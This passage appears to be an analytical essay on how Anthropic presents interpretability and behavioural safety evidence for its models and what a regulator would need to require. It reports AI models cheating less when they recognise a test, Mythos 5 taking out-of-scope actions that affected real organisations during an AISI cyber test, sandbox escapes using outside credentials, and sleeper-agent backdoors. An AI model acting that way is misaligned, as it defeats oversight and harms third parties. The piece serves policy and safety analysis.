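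These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026) that complains they are hard to use. Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The score's definition also has the problem that Joshi and colleagues found in research papers. It refers to awareness that "shape[s]" a choice, a causal claim that readouts alone can't support. This problem can be harder to notice in a percentage than in a sentence, because readers are less likely to ask what a percentage means.

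A simple behavioural test came closer to measuring the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author tried only this one change to the prompt, chosen as the most "telling" of those in an earlier post, and called the results very tentative. But the percentages are easy to understand, and measuring them did not require access to the model's internals.

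### What changed Anthropic's assessment of risk

None of these accounts attributes a decision to release or withhold a model to a finding about its internals. The clearest case of restraint is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public, as thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos*, because it could find previously unknown security flaws in essentially all important software. Anthropic gave it to organisations that could repair those flaws. The features for concealment would have been an obvious reason to withhold the model, but Anthropic's stated reason was its ability to find security flaws.

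Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models in 2026. For Opus 4.8, it still considered the risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8*. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

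One of those reports had come from a public body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On 4 August it described a test in which it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was then its usual practice, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute discovered this from the model's behaviour.

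The behaviour would show that work on internals had given Anthropic false assurance only if the earlier rating of "very low" had depended on that work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the best guide to what the rating depends on. It builds its argument about misalignment from eight claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning that a model is badly misaligned in most situations without anyone having noticed, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment assessment.

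Interpretability is part of the alignment assessment, which is one of four supports for one of the eight claims. None of the eight claims mentions interpretability. Anthropic also uses graded terms such as "somewhat unlikely" and lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

When Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic conceded that the model's greater capabilities had weakened the argument from the alignment assessment. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic said its conclusions still held because they were overdetermined, meaning that the other arguments were enough on their own. If so, someone who overestimated the evidence from internals would still have ended up with roughly the right view of Anthropic's reasons. But calling the conclusions overdetermined is also convenient, because it makes it hard to say what evidence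 would change them. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that describing each model only by how it differs from the last could let Anthropic keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible.

Behavioural tests would normally catch a mistaken claim about a model's internals, but they are becoming less reliable, which is the strongest reason to worry about future readers. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the Risk Report's warning that a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use if it can tell them apart. This makes evidence from internals both more important and harder to check.

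Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, except Fable 5.2, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

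A customer who saw only the fall from 39% to 3.1% could become far too confident, even though the claim is clearly worded. The caveat about testing would be much more useful to her than a definition of mechanistic interpretability.

The sharpest disagreement over how Anthropic classified Mythos 5.2 was about what an uncertain estimate allowed the company to say. It did not concern the model's internals, and both sides understood the terms. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that double the speed of its own AI research, and the company said that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that a later internal model of fairly similar ability sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In thezvi's view, nobody could confidently rule out a factor of two on that evidence.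 The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

There is no documented case, from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2, of anyone releasing, approving or buying a model because they misread "mechanistic interpretability". Anthropic described its work with terms such as "white-box" and "interpretability methods", which imply less than that phrase does, and its system cards put most of the caveats beside the results. Other developers may write less carefully, and companies that buy models rarely publish their reasons, so misreadings could have happened without being documented.

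The caveats are less likely to reach people who learn about a model secondhand. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research to judge how its models will behave. An official who read that list could reasonably suppose that the four methods carry similar weight and that interpretability researchers have worked out what the model does. The official would have to read the card to learn how little of the model this research covers.

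### What a rule on safety evidence would have to specify

The difference between the two technical senses would matter more in a law or contract than in a system card. Readers can judge an experiment described in a system card for themselves, but a company has to comply with a rule as written. Suppose a regulator required developers to provide "mechanistic interpretability evidence" before releasing a model. Under the broad sense, a developer could comply by submitting the results of a single probe, even if the legislators had wanted an explanation of why the model behaves as it does. If a court took the phrase to mean a complete causal account, no developer could comply, because nobody has one for a large model.

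A definition would clearly help in this case, but choosing between the two senses would not be enough. Even under a narrow definition, a developer could submit a well-tested causal account of some harmless behaviour. The regulator would do better to say which behaviour she is worried about and what the evidence has to show.

For a claim that a model does not contain some harmful mechanism, she could require the developer to state:

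- which parts of the model it examined, and how it chose them;
- whether it changed the activations or only read them;
- how often the same method finds a mechanism that researchers have planted on purpose;
- what behavioural tests showed, and whether the model appeared to recognise them as tests.

The third item supplies the *d* in the calculation above. Without it, a reader can't tell how much weight to give a failure to find anything. Researchers can already test this to some extent. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", models that behave well in ordinary safety tests but have deceptive behaviour planted in them. Researchers detected that behaviour from the models' activations. A method that detects planted behaviour may still miss behaviour that arises by itself in training, so a figure from such tests would probably be too optimistic.

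A regulator might instead reject any model that its developer can't fully explain. Barez and colleagues warn against waiting for complete understanding. They would let developers release most AI services that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, with exceptions in areas such as high-stakes uses. Their approach seems right for now, since complete explanations may never be available and an outside team found Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions without one. But the thresholds would have to account for models that behave better when they recognise a test, and nobody has yet shown how to measure that effect reliably.

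A rule would also have to cover what happens after release. Barez and colleagues point out that tools based on a model's internals can fail without producing an error message, as when a steering vector stops working or a monitor misses dangerous activations because users write in a new language or style. A statement in a system card that was accurate at release can therefore be false a few months later. The developer would have to keep testing the tool on current use and tell the regulator when it stopped working.
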